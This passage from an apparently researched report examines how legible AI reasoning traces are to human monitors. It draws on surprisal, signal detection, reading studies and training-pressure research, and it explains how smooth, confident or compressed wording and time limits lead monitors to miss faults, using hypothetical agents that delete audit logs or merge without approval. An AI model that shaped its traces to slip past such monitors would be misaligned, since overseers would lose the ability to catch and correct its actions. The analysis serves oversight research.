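An older model may also underestimate an expert monitor. In *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, Haller, Bolliger and Jäger (2024) found that the models they tested resembled readers with lower verbal intelligence, and so gave less accurate estimates for stronger readers. Specialist knowledge also matters. Oh and Linzen describe a study by Škrjanec and Demberg (2026), who trained models further on biology and physics textbooks. Some of this training improved the match with readers who knew the subject, but too much made it worse. A single reference model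 is unlikely to suit both a chemist and a software engineer reading the same chemistry trace.

### Where low surprisal misleads

Repetition lowers average surprisal while giving the reader more to do. Suppose a trace has 1,000 words that average 5 bits each, and the model then adds 500 words that repeat earlier conclusions at 1 bit each. The average falls to

$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 5 + 500 \times 1}{1{,}500} \approx 3.7 \text{ bits}$$

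so the trace appears to have become easier. At about 240 milliseconds a word, the extra text would take two minutes to read. Its low surprisal would save only about 6 seconds of that, if each bit is worth 3 milliseconds. People may skim what they recognise, but they gain less from repetition than a model does. Oh and Linzen report that models gave words in repeated passages probabilities close to 1, while readers sped up much less than they would have if they had remembered the text word for word.

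Adding up the bits instead of averaging them corrects the direction of the error, but the added reading time it predicts is still too small. The repeated text adds 500 bits, which at 3 milliseconds each is only 1.5 seconds. A sensible estimate of reading time has to include the number of words separately.

Private meanings are a different problem because they can leave surprisal low for both the model and the reader. In the earlier example, where "window" means an unchecked step, every word is ordinary, so neither surprisal nor reading time would reveal the misunderstanding.

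Surprisal can also be high at mistakes that people overlook. If a trace contains "48 × 17 = 826", a model that is good at arithmetic will give the 2 a low probability, because the correct answer is 816. A person who isn't checking the calculation may read straight past it. The high surprisal would then be useful for finding the error, but it would not show that the sentence is hard to read. A weaker reference model that can't do the multiplication would give the 2 lower surprisal, which might be closer to how a human reads it.

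### Nonsense and foreign words

Smith and Levy found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal for words of up to about 20 bits in text that made sense. At 3 milliseconds per bit, a meaningless 20-bit word should take only about 45 milliseconds longer to read than an ordinary 5-bit word. That might be roughly right for someone who reads on past a phrase like "parted disclaim marinade", but far too low for someone who stops to work out what it means. Neither reader will understand the phrase, so reading time would not measure the effort of comprehension.

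Surprisal is also hard to measure for broken strings. A language model might split "Hydrogenate24difficult87hoProblem" into ten tokens, and the usual method adds up their surprisals. If each token had 12 bits of surprisal, the string would count as one word of 120 bits, six times the top of the range that Smith and Levy tested. The total would also depend partly on how the model divides text.

When a trace mixes languages, its surprisal score depends on which languages the reference model was trained on. A multilingual model may assign a fairly high probability to a Chinese "therefore" in an English sentence, especially if the trace has switched languages before, but a monitor who knows no Chinese can't read the word. Surprisal can at best flag such passages as unusual for a given reader, without showing how much of them the reader will understand.

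### Evenness of information

Average surprisal also hides how the difficulty is distributed. According to the uniform information density hypothesis, speakers and writers tend to spread information evenly so as not to overload their audience. Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, give a common way to formalise the idea. If s is the surprisal of each of N words, and c is a fixed cost per word, total effort is

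$$E \propto \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n^{\,k} + cN, \qquad k > 1$$

Because k is greater than 1, bits concentrated in one word contribute more than the same number spread over several. With k = 2, four words of 2 bits each contribute 4 × 2² = 16 units, but one word of 8 bits and three of 0 contribute 8² = 64. With k = 1, the linear relationship that most reading data support, both would contribute 8.

Gwak and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning traces, but they measured something different from surprisal. At each token, they calculated the entropy of the model's own predictions, which is high when the model is unsure what to write next:

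$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

They averaged this over each step of the trace, treating a blank line as the end of a step. A trace whose averages varied little from start to finish was globally even, and one whose averages rarely jumped sharply between neighbouring steps was locally even.

Correct traces tended to be locally even and globally uneven. On AIME 2025, their entropy typically fluctuated at first and then fell steadily towards zero as the model settled on an answer. The entropy of incorrect traces stayed noisy, with occasional spikes. The researchers had each model write five traces per problem and then used evenness to choose one. For a small version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen, 40% of traces were right on average. Choosing the most locally even trace raised accuracy to 53%, and choosing the least locally even one lowered it to 27%.

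The gains were smaller for a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, which went from 67% to 69%. There were also exceptions, such as the HMMT 2025 competition, where a Llama-based version of DeepSeek-R1 did better with globally even traces, at 27% against 18%.

None of this shows that traces with more even entropy are easier to read, because entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next word, not the reader's difficulty. A model can assign high probability to every word of a private shorthand, giving the trace low, even entropy although a person couldn't understand it. A model might also give "so" and "therefore" similar probabilities, which would raise the entropy without making the trace harder to read.

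The readability evaluation compared evenness of surprisal, computed with a separate reference model, against how people read. For single sentences, evenness tracked reading about as well as the best readability scores, but this result did not clearly carry over to whole passages. Applied to traces, such a measure would describe the reader's experience better, provided that the reference model suits the reader.

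### Scoring two versions of a sentence

Suppose an agent's trace contains the sentence "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In software development, merging a change means adding it to the shared code, and landing it means much the same. The sentence can be rewritten as "Only owners can merge."

The Flesch–Kincaid formula prefers the rewrite. The original has 7 words and 12 syllables, which gives

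$$0.39 \times 7 + 11.8 \times \frac{12}{7} - 15.59 \approx 7.4$$

and the rewrite, with 4 words and 6 syllables, gets 3.7. But if "owner-gated" counts as two words, the original drops to 5.2, so more than half of the difference depends on a hyphen. Replacing "land" with "merge" would help most readers, yet it would leave the score unchanged because both words have one syllable.

The next table uses surprisal values invented for illustration. The first column shows values for a reference model trained on ordinary English prose, and the second shows values for the model that wrote the trace.

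| | Model of ordinary prose (bits) | Model that wrote the trace (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 10 | 5 |
| is | 3 | 1 |
| owner-gated | 20 | 4 |
| only | 6 | 3 |
| owners | 2 | 1 |
| can | 1 | 1 |
| land | 10 | 1 |
| **Original, total** | **52** | **16** |
| Only | 8 | 7 |
| owners | 10 | 6 |
| can | 2 | 2 |
| merge | 6 | 7 |
| **Rewrite, total** | **26** | **22** |

The rewrite's surprisal is 26 bits lower than the original's under the model of ordinary prose, but 6 bits higher under the model that wrote the trace, because that model assigns high probability to its own jargon. A developer who measured surprisal with the second model would conclude that the clearer sentence was harder to read.

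At 3 milliseconds per bit, the 26 bits come to 78 milliseconds. The three extra words take about 720 milliseconds to read at an ordinary pace. Neither figure includes the time a reader may need to see that the two halves of the original state the same rule. Someone who doesn't know the jargon might think that merging and landing are separate actions with separate permissions. A monitor could read the sentence at normal speed and still misjudge whether the agent was allowed to merge.

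### Eighteen seconds in twelve minutes

Higher average surprisal adds little to the time it takes to read a whole trace. At 3 milliseconds per bit, a 3,000-word trace that averages 2 bits per word more than a plainer version of the same length takes 3,000 × 2 × 0.003 = 18 seconds longer to read. The plainer version takes 12.5 minutes at 240 words a minute, so the harder wording adds only 2.4%. To add one minute, the wording would have to average 6.7 extra bits per word, which would make a typical word about 100 times less probable.

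The same 6,000 extra bits could instead all fall on 300 of the 3,000 words, at 20 extra bits each, and one word in ten might then be close to meaningless. The straight-line estimate would still be 18 seconds, but a monitor who could probably follow the first trace with slightly more effort might not be able to follow this one at all.

For oversight, a developer can use surprisal to list the passages that a suitable reference model finds least predictable, so that a person can read them and judge whether they make sense. The predicted total reading time is the least useful result. If monitors take several minutes longer over one trace than over another of the same length, they are probably rereading and checking. Developers can find out by recording where monitors look back and asking what they understood.

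## Do monitors miss more when a trace is hard to read?

A few experiments have counted the mistakes people make when they check short reasoning traces. For longer and more awkward traces, the best guide is research on contracts, proofreading and other ordinary reading. It suggests that hard text leaves readers with less attention for errors, but that readers also miss some errors because the surrounding text is easy to read.

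### Skill and caution

Flagging a faulty trace is a hit, failing to flag it is a miss, and flagging a sound trace is a false alarm. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor who flagged every trace would never miss a fault.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that each trace arouses some amount of suspicion, and that the monitor flags the trace if the suspicion passes a threshold. Suspicion varies from trace to trace along a bell curve, and faulty traces arouse more of it on average than sound ones. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the monitor's sensitivity, or d′. The monitor's general readiness to flag is the response bias. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

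$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.1) is about −1.28. A monitor with 80% hits and 10% false alarms therefore has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A monitor with 60% hits and 20% false alarms has a d′ of about 1.1, and one who guesses has a d′ of 0.

A trace that is hard to read could make sound and faulty reasoning more difficult to tell apart, which would lower d′. But it could also just make the reader uneasy. Suppose awkward wording adds 0.44 standard deviations of suspicion to every trace, sound or faulty, and the threshold stays where it was. The first monitor then flags more of everything and is no better or worse at telling the traces apart. Very smooth wording might do the opposite:

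| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor | 80% | 10% | 2.1 |
| Every trace seems more suspicious | 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| Every trace seems less suspicious | 66% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Sound and faulty traces are harder to tell apart | 60% | 20% | 1.1 |

Counting only misses would hide the extra false alarms in the second row and make awkward wording look helpful to monitors. The drawback is clear when faults are rare. If 10 traces in 1,000 are faulty, the first monitor catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. The more suspicious monitor catches 9 but raises 198 false alarms, each of which somebody has to investigate. The monitor in the last row, which is less sensitive, also raises 198 false alarms but catches only 6 faulty traces.

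### What people catch in short traces

Park, Deng and colleagues ran the largest experiment, with 800 people recruited online (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025). Each person saw one picture with a short text about a moral situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and planted one kind of error in the rest. The d′ values below are calculated from the percentages, as if all the participants were one monitor.

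| Reasoning | People who flagged an error | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | |
| A necessary step is missing | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| One statement contradicts another | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| A detail is invented | 66.3% | 1.4 |

About 60% of people did not notice that a step was missing. Leaving out a step is a failure of coverage, and it leaves nothing odd on the page for a reader to notice. People who checked the altered texts judged 97.5% of them still coherent, so difficult wording probably doesn't explain most of the misses. Park and colleagues suggest that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

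Participants who overlooked an error rated their trust in the model at 3.12 out of 7, almost the same as the 3.23 from people who had read sound reasoning. Those who noticed the error rated their trust at 1.99.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing whether ease of reading matters, because its experiment changed the layout of a trace but not its reasoning. In the experiment, 125 students each checked ten solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read plain text. The others used an interactive layout that showed the solution as text with colour-coded numbers, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram linking each quantity to the ones it came from.

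Students judged 73.5% of the plain-text solutions correctly, compared with 85.6% for the diagram and just over 80% for the other two layouts. But nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. A layout that simply made students more suspicious would therefore also have raised the score. Finding the faulty step is harder to do by suspicion alone, and students found it for 66.1% of the errors in plain text and 85.2% in the diagram. They were also slightly faster with the diagram, at 58 seconds a solution against 65, although that difference may be due to chance.

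This is the best available evidence that people catch more errors when a trace is easier to follow. It is more about how the steps are arranged than how hard the sentences are to read. The interactive layouts also put a summary of the problem beside the solution, which may by itself have helped people catch errors.

### When a format feels hard

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) also measured false alarms. The researchers had GPT-5 answer the same questions in six formats, planted errors in some of the results, and asked 50 people to find the errors. The participants also rated how easy each format was to understand, based on a different problem.

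| Format | Ease of understanding (out of 5) | Faulty step located | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 4.12 | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Direct answer | 3.66 | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 3.62 | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Most common answer from several attempts | 3.61 | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Series of smaller problems | 3.28 | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 3.08 | 52.2% | 17.4% |

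Across the six formats, people tended to raise more false alarms when a format was harder to understand, with a correlation of −0.79 between ease of understanding and false alarms. Ease of understanding was more weakly correlated with locating the faulty step, at 0.48. Participants rated the series of smaller problems the second hardest format to understand, and they still located 90.5% of its errors, but they also reported errors in a fifth of the sound versions. A harder format may have made them more suspicious without making errors much harder to find.

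The samples are too small to settle this. Each participant judged one trace per format, so each format had at most 50 judgments, split between sound and faulty traces. Two false alarms in 26 sound traces and five in 24 would produce the gap between 7.7% and 20.8%. The traces were also only about four steps long.

Participants' opinions were a poor guide to their performance. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made it easiest to locate an error, the series of smaller problems got the most votes, although it had the highest rate of false alarms. Participants liked the plan followed by a solution best overall, but they located only 57.1% of the errors in that format.

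Two other studies asked people about reasoning traces without measuring what they detected. For Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, 100 people read answers to questions about events that overlapped in time. Each person saw one of four kinds of trace:

| Trace | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
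| DeepSeek-R1's own trace | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of that trace | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

R1's own traces also frustrated readers the most. But nobody had to find an error, so these are opinions about effort and don't show whether readers of the raw traces would have missed more errors. A summary could be pleasant to read and still omit the one wrong step.

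The other study, *When the Chain Breaks*, had 16 people diagnose errors with ReasonDiag, a tool that draws a trace as a diagram and marks suspected errors in red. Users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate faulty steps, but this is again an opinion, and the tool had already marked the suspected errors for them. In a separate technical test, the automatic detector found 80% of the real errors, but only 31% of its marks were right. Users therefore have to reject about two false marks for every true one, which they can do only if they understand the marked sentences.

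### Sentences that are hard to remember

Wording can make a contract harder to understand even when the meaning stays the same. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022) compared contracts with other kinds of writing, about 10 million words in all. According to their abstract (reproduced in beSpacific's *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*), contracts have more rare jargon, passive verbs, odd capitalisation and centre-embedded clauses. A centre-embedded clause interrupts another clause, as in the earlier sentence about the fee that the bank that the lender owns charges.

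The researchers then tested passages with and without these features. According to JD Supra, a legal publisher, the 184 readers understood and remembered less of the passages that had them. Centre-embedding reduced recall the most.

Legal expertise did not remove the effect in a later study of 105 American lawyers, which Scientific American describes in *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*. The lawyers recalled about 45% of the content of legalese and just over 50% of the content of plain versions, according to MIT News.

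This research predicts that monitors will have trouble with errors they can spot only by connecting two distant statements. Suppose a trace begins with the rule that only the owner may approve changes to the payment code. Forty lines later it reads, "The reviewer has approved the change, so I can merge it." The second sentence looks fine on its own, so the monitor has to remember the rule, and will miss the violation if the wording in between has made the rule harder to retain. Monitors should have less trouble catching a mistake within a single step, such as 3 × 4 = 15.

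We can only infer that monitors miss more when a trace is hard to read, because the readers of the contracts answered questions about what the text meant, and the text contained no planted errors. The effect on lawyers was also modest. If monitors remembered five percentage points less, they would miss some violations, but most of what they forgot would be harmless.

### What the monitor is looking for

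The same wording can take some readers more effort than others, depending on why they are reading. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking*, used the OneStop eye-tracking data, in which half of the readers knew the question in advance. Reading time rose roughly linearly with surprisal in both groups, but less steeply for readers who knew the question. Surprisal was also worse at predicting those readers' times, and it had less effect when people read an article for the second time.

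The researchers tried to improve the predictions by giving the language model the same information the readers had. Adding the question to the model's context did not improve predictions for people who read with a question in mind. Adding an earlier copy of the paragraph, to imitate a second reading, brought the model's surprisal values close to zero, and they no longer predicted reading time.

Shubi and colleagues found that readers who knew the question also gave more correct answers, even though unexpected words slowed them down less. Similarly, a monitor who wants to know only whether an agent changed the tests might pass over strange wording elsewhere and still answer correctly. But the same monitor could miss a different problem, such as a deleted log file, in a passage that seemed irrelevant.

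Proofreading can have the opposite effect. In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability* (Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues, 2014), people first read sentences for meaning and then checked others for spelling errors. In one experiment, swapping two letters made a non-word, such as "trcak" for "track". In the other, the swap made a real word that did not fit the sentence, such as "trial" for "trail" in a sentence about runners training on "the trial behind the high school". Each experiment had 48 participants, and a third of the sentences they proofread contained an error.

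| | Letter strings that are not words | Real but wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 89% | 81% |
| False alarms | 2% | 3 to 4% |
| d′ | 3.05 | 2.53 |

Proofreaders caught fewer of the real words and raised slightly more false alarms, so their sensitivity was lower and they were not merely being more cautious. They also changed how they read the sentences that had no errors. Some of these contained a predictable word, as in "pull up the weeds", and others a less predictable one, such as "roses". The next table shows how much longer people looked at the less predictable word in total, including any rereading:

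| | Reading for meaning | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for strings that are not words | 22 ms | 17 ms |
| Looking for real but wrong words | 21 ms | 75 ms |

A reader can spot "trcak" just by knowing that it isn't a word, but spotting "trial" requires considering whether it makes sense in the sentence. When readers check for sense, an unexpected but correct word such as "roses" also needs a second look. The increase was reliable only in total reading time, which suggests that it came from rereading and checking.

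A monitor who searches a trace for one fact will probably respond less to surprisal than an ordinary reader, while one who checks whether every statement makes sense may respond several times more. The usual slope of 2 to 4 milliseconds per bit could therefore be too high or too low for monitors. If anything, a monitor who slows down at unexpected words is more likely to be doing the job properly.

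### Errors that read smoothly

Many people who hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion. Listeners do not check the name because Moses is close to Noah in meaning and fits the biblical setting.

Something similar could happen in a trace. If the rule is that the owner must approve a change, the sentence "The author approved it, so I can merge" still sounds right, because either person could plausibly appear in it and on many projects they are the same person. The incorrect word, "author", has low surprisal and takes little time to read.

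Similarly, proofreaders are more likely to miss a misspelling when it closely resembles a familiar or expected word. Schotter and colleagues review earlier experiments in which proofreaders overlooked "grean" more often than "sleat", apparently because "green" is a much more common word than "sleet". They also overlooked "mail" in place of "male" more often than "mile", because "mail" sounds the same as the intended word.

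Tone may also affect whether people notice errors. Park and colleagues rewrote their traces with either hedges, such as "might" and "perhaps", or confident words, such as "definitely" and "obvious". People flagged errors in 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone makes people less likely to detect errors, most of all when a step is missing.

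A shift in response bias could explain much of this. The three percentages average about 46%, but people flagged about 58% of the traces that contained an error, so the figures for tone seem to include traces without errors. If people who read confident text flagged fewer traces of both kinds, they would also have raised fewer false alarms, and their sensitivity might have been the same. The result would still matter to a developer who cares more about misses than about false alarms.

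Real traces can become more confident as they go on. One participant in *When the Chain Breaks* followed a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to recall the statistics of baseball players from 1977. The model first qualified its figures with "but I'm not sure", then later repeated them as established facts, although it had not checked anything in between. A monitor who read only the second half would see no reason to doubt the figures.

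Readers may also trust simple text more because it is pleasant to read. *From complexity to clarity* reviews evidence that people prefer simple wording and think scientists are more intelligent when they write "job" instead of "occupation". Such studies measure readers' impressions, not whether they notice errors. The review also limits its claim to readers with no particular goal, whereas a monitor has one. Smooth wording is probably most dangerous when a monitor has stopped checking the trace and is just reading it. Training that rewards traces for winning people's approval might encourage such wording.

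### Where to expect the misses

There are thus two rival claims. One is that monitors miss errors because the text is hard, and the other is that they miss errors because the text is easy. They predict different misses:

| | If difficulty causes misses | If smoothness causes misses |
|---|---|---|
| Passages where monitors miss errors | Slow to read, with high surprisal | Quick to read, with low surprisal |
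| Typical missed error | A conflict between distant steps, or a fault in compressed or tangled text | A wrong word that fits, a missing step, a euphemism or a confident guess |
| False alarms | Common in hard passages | Rare in smooth passages |
| Effect of putting a trace into plainer words | Monitors catch more errors | Monitors catch fewer errors |

Each claim has some support. The students who used the diagrams found more faulty steps, which fits the first. People often overlooked the missing steps in the moral reasoning and the wrong words in the proofreading task, and both texts were easy to read, which fits the second. However, neither of those two experiments put the same error into both an easy text and a hard one. They show that some errors are easy to miss, but not that people would have caught them in harder text.

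Both claims can be true if high surprisal at the error helps a monitor notice it, while high surprisal in the surrounding text makes it harder to notice. Suppose an agent writes, "I ran the tests. I deleted the audit log. I ran the tests again." The middle sentence stands out because it is unexpected. If the agent instead writes, "tests ok; rm aud.log post-land; owner-gate n/a; rerun ok," the deletion is still there, but a reader who finds every phrase strange has no reason to stop at that one.

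If this is right, a trace's average surprisal will predict misses poorly, because it combines the surprisal of the faulty step with that of the steps around it. Comparing the two would predict misses better, but a developer could do this only for traces whose errors are already known. The comparison would also fail for some errors, such as a missing step or an ordinary word used with a private meaning, because they have no unusual surprisal to compare.

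The first claim probably holds for errors that readers must connect several steps to notice, because the evidence from both diagrams and contracts supports it. Plainer wording should help readers catch those errors, but it is unlikely to help with "reference value" or "the author approved it", which are already plain. Results from model monitors are just as uneven. Roytburg and colleagues found that higher transfer utility was associated with fewer false alarms in mathematics but not in science.

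### Twelve to fifteen minutes a trace

All these experiments used texts that people could read in full. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study needed about a minute for each solution, which had four to seven steps. The traces that developers want to monitor can be far longer. Take a trace of 3,800 to 4,800 tokens, at 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 238 words a minute:

$$\frac{3{,}800 \times 0.75}{238} \approx 12 \text{ minutes} \qquad \frac{4{,}800 \times 0.75}{238} \approx 15 \text{ minutes}$$

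That is the time for one ordinary reading, and checking takes longer. When Schotter and colleagues' participants checked for wrong words that were correctly spelled, they spent about 48% more time on the measured words than when reading for meaning. If a monitor slowed down as much over a whole trace, checking it would take 18 to 22 minutes, not counting time for calculations or looking things up.

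A person could do this for a few traces but not for hundreds. The investigators of the July 2026 incident at OpenAI had six days for about 1,300 transcripts. If the transcripts had been this long, reading each one once would have taken the investigators a combined 260 to 330 hours, or more than 40 hours a day.

Monitors are therefore likely to skim. *One page of text*, which compares the eye movements of people who read, skimmed or spell-checked a page, notes that skimming can be an efficient way to get an overview. An overview may be enough to see what an agent was trying to do, but it is much less likely to reveal a single bad step.

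A simple calculation gives an idea of the loss. Suppose a monitor who reads everything has 80% hits and 10% false alarms, as before, but now has only three minutes for a trace that takes twelve. The monitor reads a quarter of it, chosen at random, and the trace has one faulty step. There is a 25% chance that the monitor reads the faulty step and then flags the trace 80% of the time. Otherwise the trace looks sound, and the monitor flags it 10% of the time. The hit rate becomes

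$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.275$$

or about 28%. With false alarms still at 10%, d′ falls from 2.1 to 0.7, although the wording has not changed at all. The effect of the time limit could easily exceed that of difficult sentences. As calculated earlier, two extra bits of surprisal per word add only 18 seconds to a 3,000-word trace.

Real monitors would choose passages deliberately rather than at random, which would reduce the loss if they chose well. They might read the plan and the conclusion, or search for words such as "test" and "delete". But it is hard to know which steps matter before reading them. Lim and colleagues showed people traces of about four steps and asked which step led most directly to the answer. The participants' agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed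 this much even when they could see every step, so two monitors who skim a trace with hundreds of steps will probably read different parts of it.

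## Which training pressures make traces harder to read?

The length and wording of a trace depend largely on what developers reward in training. A reward for correct answers allows any writing that leads to them. A length penalty encourages shorter traces, and a grader that sees the trace encourages writing that it scores highly. Only some of these pressures should make traces slower to read.

### Drift without limit

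In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Michael Sullivan and Alexander Koller asked how far outcome-based reinforcement learning can carry a model's wording away from human language. They treat the model as a probability distribution π over pairs of a trace z and an answer y, given a question x. P is the distribution of what people would write, which nobody can calculate. Language drift is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, here in bits:

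$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y} P(z,y \mid x)\,\log_2 \frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

Drift measures how much higher the surprisal of human-written text is under the model than under a perfect model of people. A monitor has the opposite problem of being surprised by the model's text. Drift can be high even when that text is easy for a person to read. Suppose that people solving a simple problem write "so r is 3" half the time and "therefore r is 3" the other half, while a model writes "so" 99% of the time. Its drift is 2.3 bits. If the model writes "so" 99.9% of the time, its drift is 4.0 bits, and drift grows without limit as "therefore" disappears, although everything the model writes is plain English.

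To prove that rewarding correct answers sets no limit on drift, Sullivan and Koller mix any starting model with a second one that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write and then gives the best answer. As the second model's share grows, the reward never falls, because no model gives better answers than the second one. Human-like traces become arbitrarily rare, so the drift becomes arbitrarily large. Training could therefore end in unreadable traces without any loss of reward, though Sullivan and Koller write that this kind of training permits drift and does not in itself cause it.

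Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce example traces and answers. The second theorem states that this training, by contrast, keeps the model's drift below a finite limit as long as the model never gets worse at predicting its examples. The limit depends on the starting model and on how far the examples are from human language.

The limit in the proof is finite, but it can be enormous for texts of hundreds of words. It includes the largest ratio, over every possible trace and answer, between the probability that people would write that text and its probability among the examples. Sullivan and Koller accept that a particular model could drift further under fine-tuning than under reinforcement learning. The examples also matter, because a model that learns from another model's odd traces will learn to write oddly.

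### Does a higher reward require a stranger trace?

The third theorem is the most worrying for oversight. It states that for any limit on drift, a model with a looser limit can earn a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept more and more drift to keep improving models in this way.

The argument starts from the best possible model, which always gives the most probable correct answer. The proof assumes that people give every possible answer at least occasionally, including the wrong ones. A model that assigns wrong answers zero probability therefore has infinite drift. Any model with finite drift falls short of the best one, and moving it slightly closer raises both its reward and its drift.

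But the drift in this argument can come entirely from the answers. The divergence splits into two parts:

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z \mid x))\big]}_{\text{drift in the trace}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(y \mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid x,z))\big]}_{\text{drift in the answer}}$$

Suppose people get 12 divided by 4 wrong once in a hundred attempts, and a model writes exactly the same traces but gets it wrong once in a million. The first part of the drift is zero, and the second is 0.12 bits. If the model's error rate falls to one in a trillion, the second part rises to 0.32 bits, and it grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. Reward and drift both increase, as the theorem requires, but the traces are still exactly what people would write.

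Sullivan and Koller acknowledge this, and respond with the example of a task that people usually fail, where human traces mostly lead to wrong answers. If a model kept the human traces but answered correctly, the bad reasoning in its traces would no longer reflect how it reached its answers.

This reply shows that the traces must change on hard tasks, but a correct argument in clear English would be enough of a change. A mathematician who solves a problem that everyone else gets wrong also writes something that most people would not have written. The theorem therefore does not show that readable traces limit what a model can achieve. It also does not establish how much reward a model would lose under a given limit on drift. Sullivan and Koller say this loss probably varies by task and may sometimes be very small.

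### Three small models

They also tested whether drift occurs in practice. They trained three small models that had learned only to predict text (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning on the answers alone and by supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for 30 training runs in total.

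Because nobody can calculate drift directly, the researchers measured how well other models could follow the traces. Three small chat models saw the first tenth of each trace, then the first two tenths, and so on up to nine tenths, without seeing the question. Each time, they guessed the final answer. A guess counted as a success if it matched the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was right. The researchers also had models from the other four seeds read the traces, to find out whether models with the same training had drifted in the same direction.

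| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Problems solved after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Difference in legibility to the chat models | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same, between versions of similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Difference in legibility to models from other seeds | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |

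A negative difference means the traces were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning. Each figure is the area under a curve that runs through all the cut-off points, so its sign is more informative than its exact size.

Llama and Gemma became less legible, but Qwen did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute this difference to what each model had to learn. Before training, Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems, but it often kept writing after its answer and made up more questions. About two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve almost none of the problems and had to learn new behaviour. The researchers think new wording is a side effect of learning new behaviour. If so, drift would be worst on the tasks that advance a model's abilities.

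That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the contrast depends on one model, and Qwen differs from the other two in much besides its head start. The test also does not separate legibility from the order in which information appears. A trace that restates the question before calculating anything gives a reader less new information by the halfway point, even if every sentence is clear. The readers were all small models, not people. Sullivan and Koller say they found only one suitable dataset, the drift they saw was milder than in some leading models, and they have not tested the third theorem experimentally.

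Their sample traces show the milder drift. In one problem, three customers buy one DVD each and two customers buy two each. After reinforcement learning, a Llama model writes that the number of "customers who bought 2 DVDs is 2 × 2 = 4", but four is the number of DVDs those two customers bought. The model then adds 3 and 4 and gets the right total of 7 DVDs. In another trace, "the cost of the dog" means the cost of grooming it.

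These sentences are grammatical and use common words. They are closer to the invented "window" example than to "parted disclaim marinade", because a familiar word has begun to stand for something else. Surprisal might rise a little at the odd arithmetic, but a person could easily read the line at normal speed and misunderstand how many customers there were.

### What a length penalty removes

Long traces cost money to generate, so developers often reward shorter ones. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested what this does to GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model. Anwar and colleagues had the model answer each science question eight times. If all eight answers were right, they reduced the reward for the longer responses:

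$$r_i = c_i - g \cdot \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\text{median}}}{\ell_{\text{max}} - \ell_{\text{median}}}\right)$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, ℓ is the response's length, and g is 1 only when all eight answers are right. If the median response has 600 tokens and the longest has 1,000, a response of 600 tokens or fewer gets the full reward of 1, one of 800 gets 0.5, and the longest gets 0.

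A language model then graded the traces for coverage and legibility on the 0 to 4 scale of Emmons and colleagues. The researchers combined the two grades by taking the square root of their product.

| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trace on science questions (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Combined grade, science (GPQA-Diamond) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Correct answers, science | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
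| Combined grade, mathematics (AIME) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| Correct answers, mathematics | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

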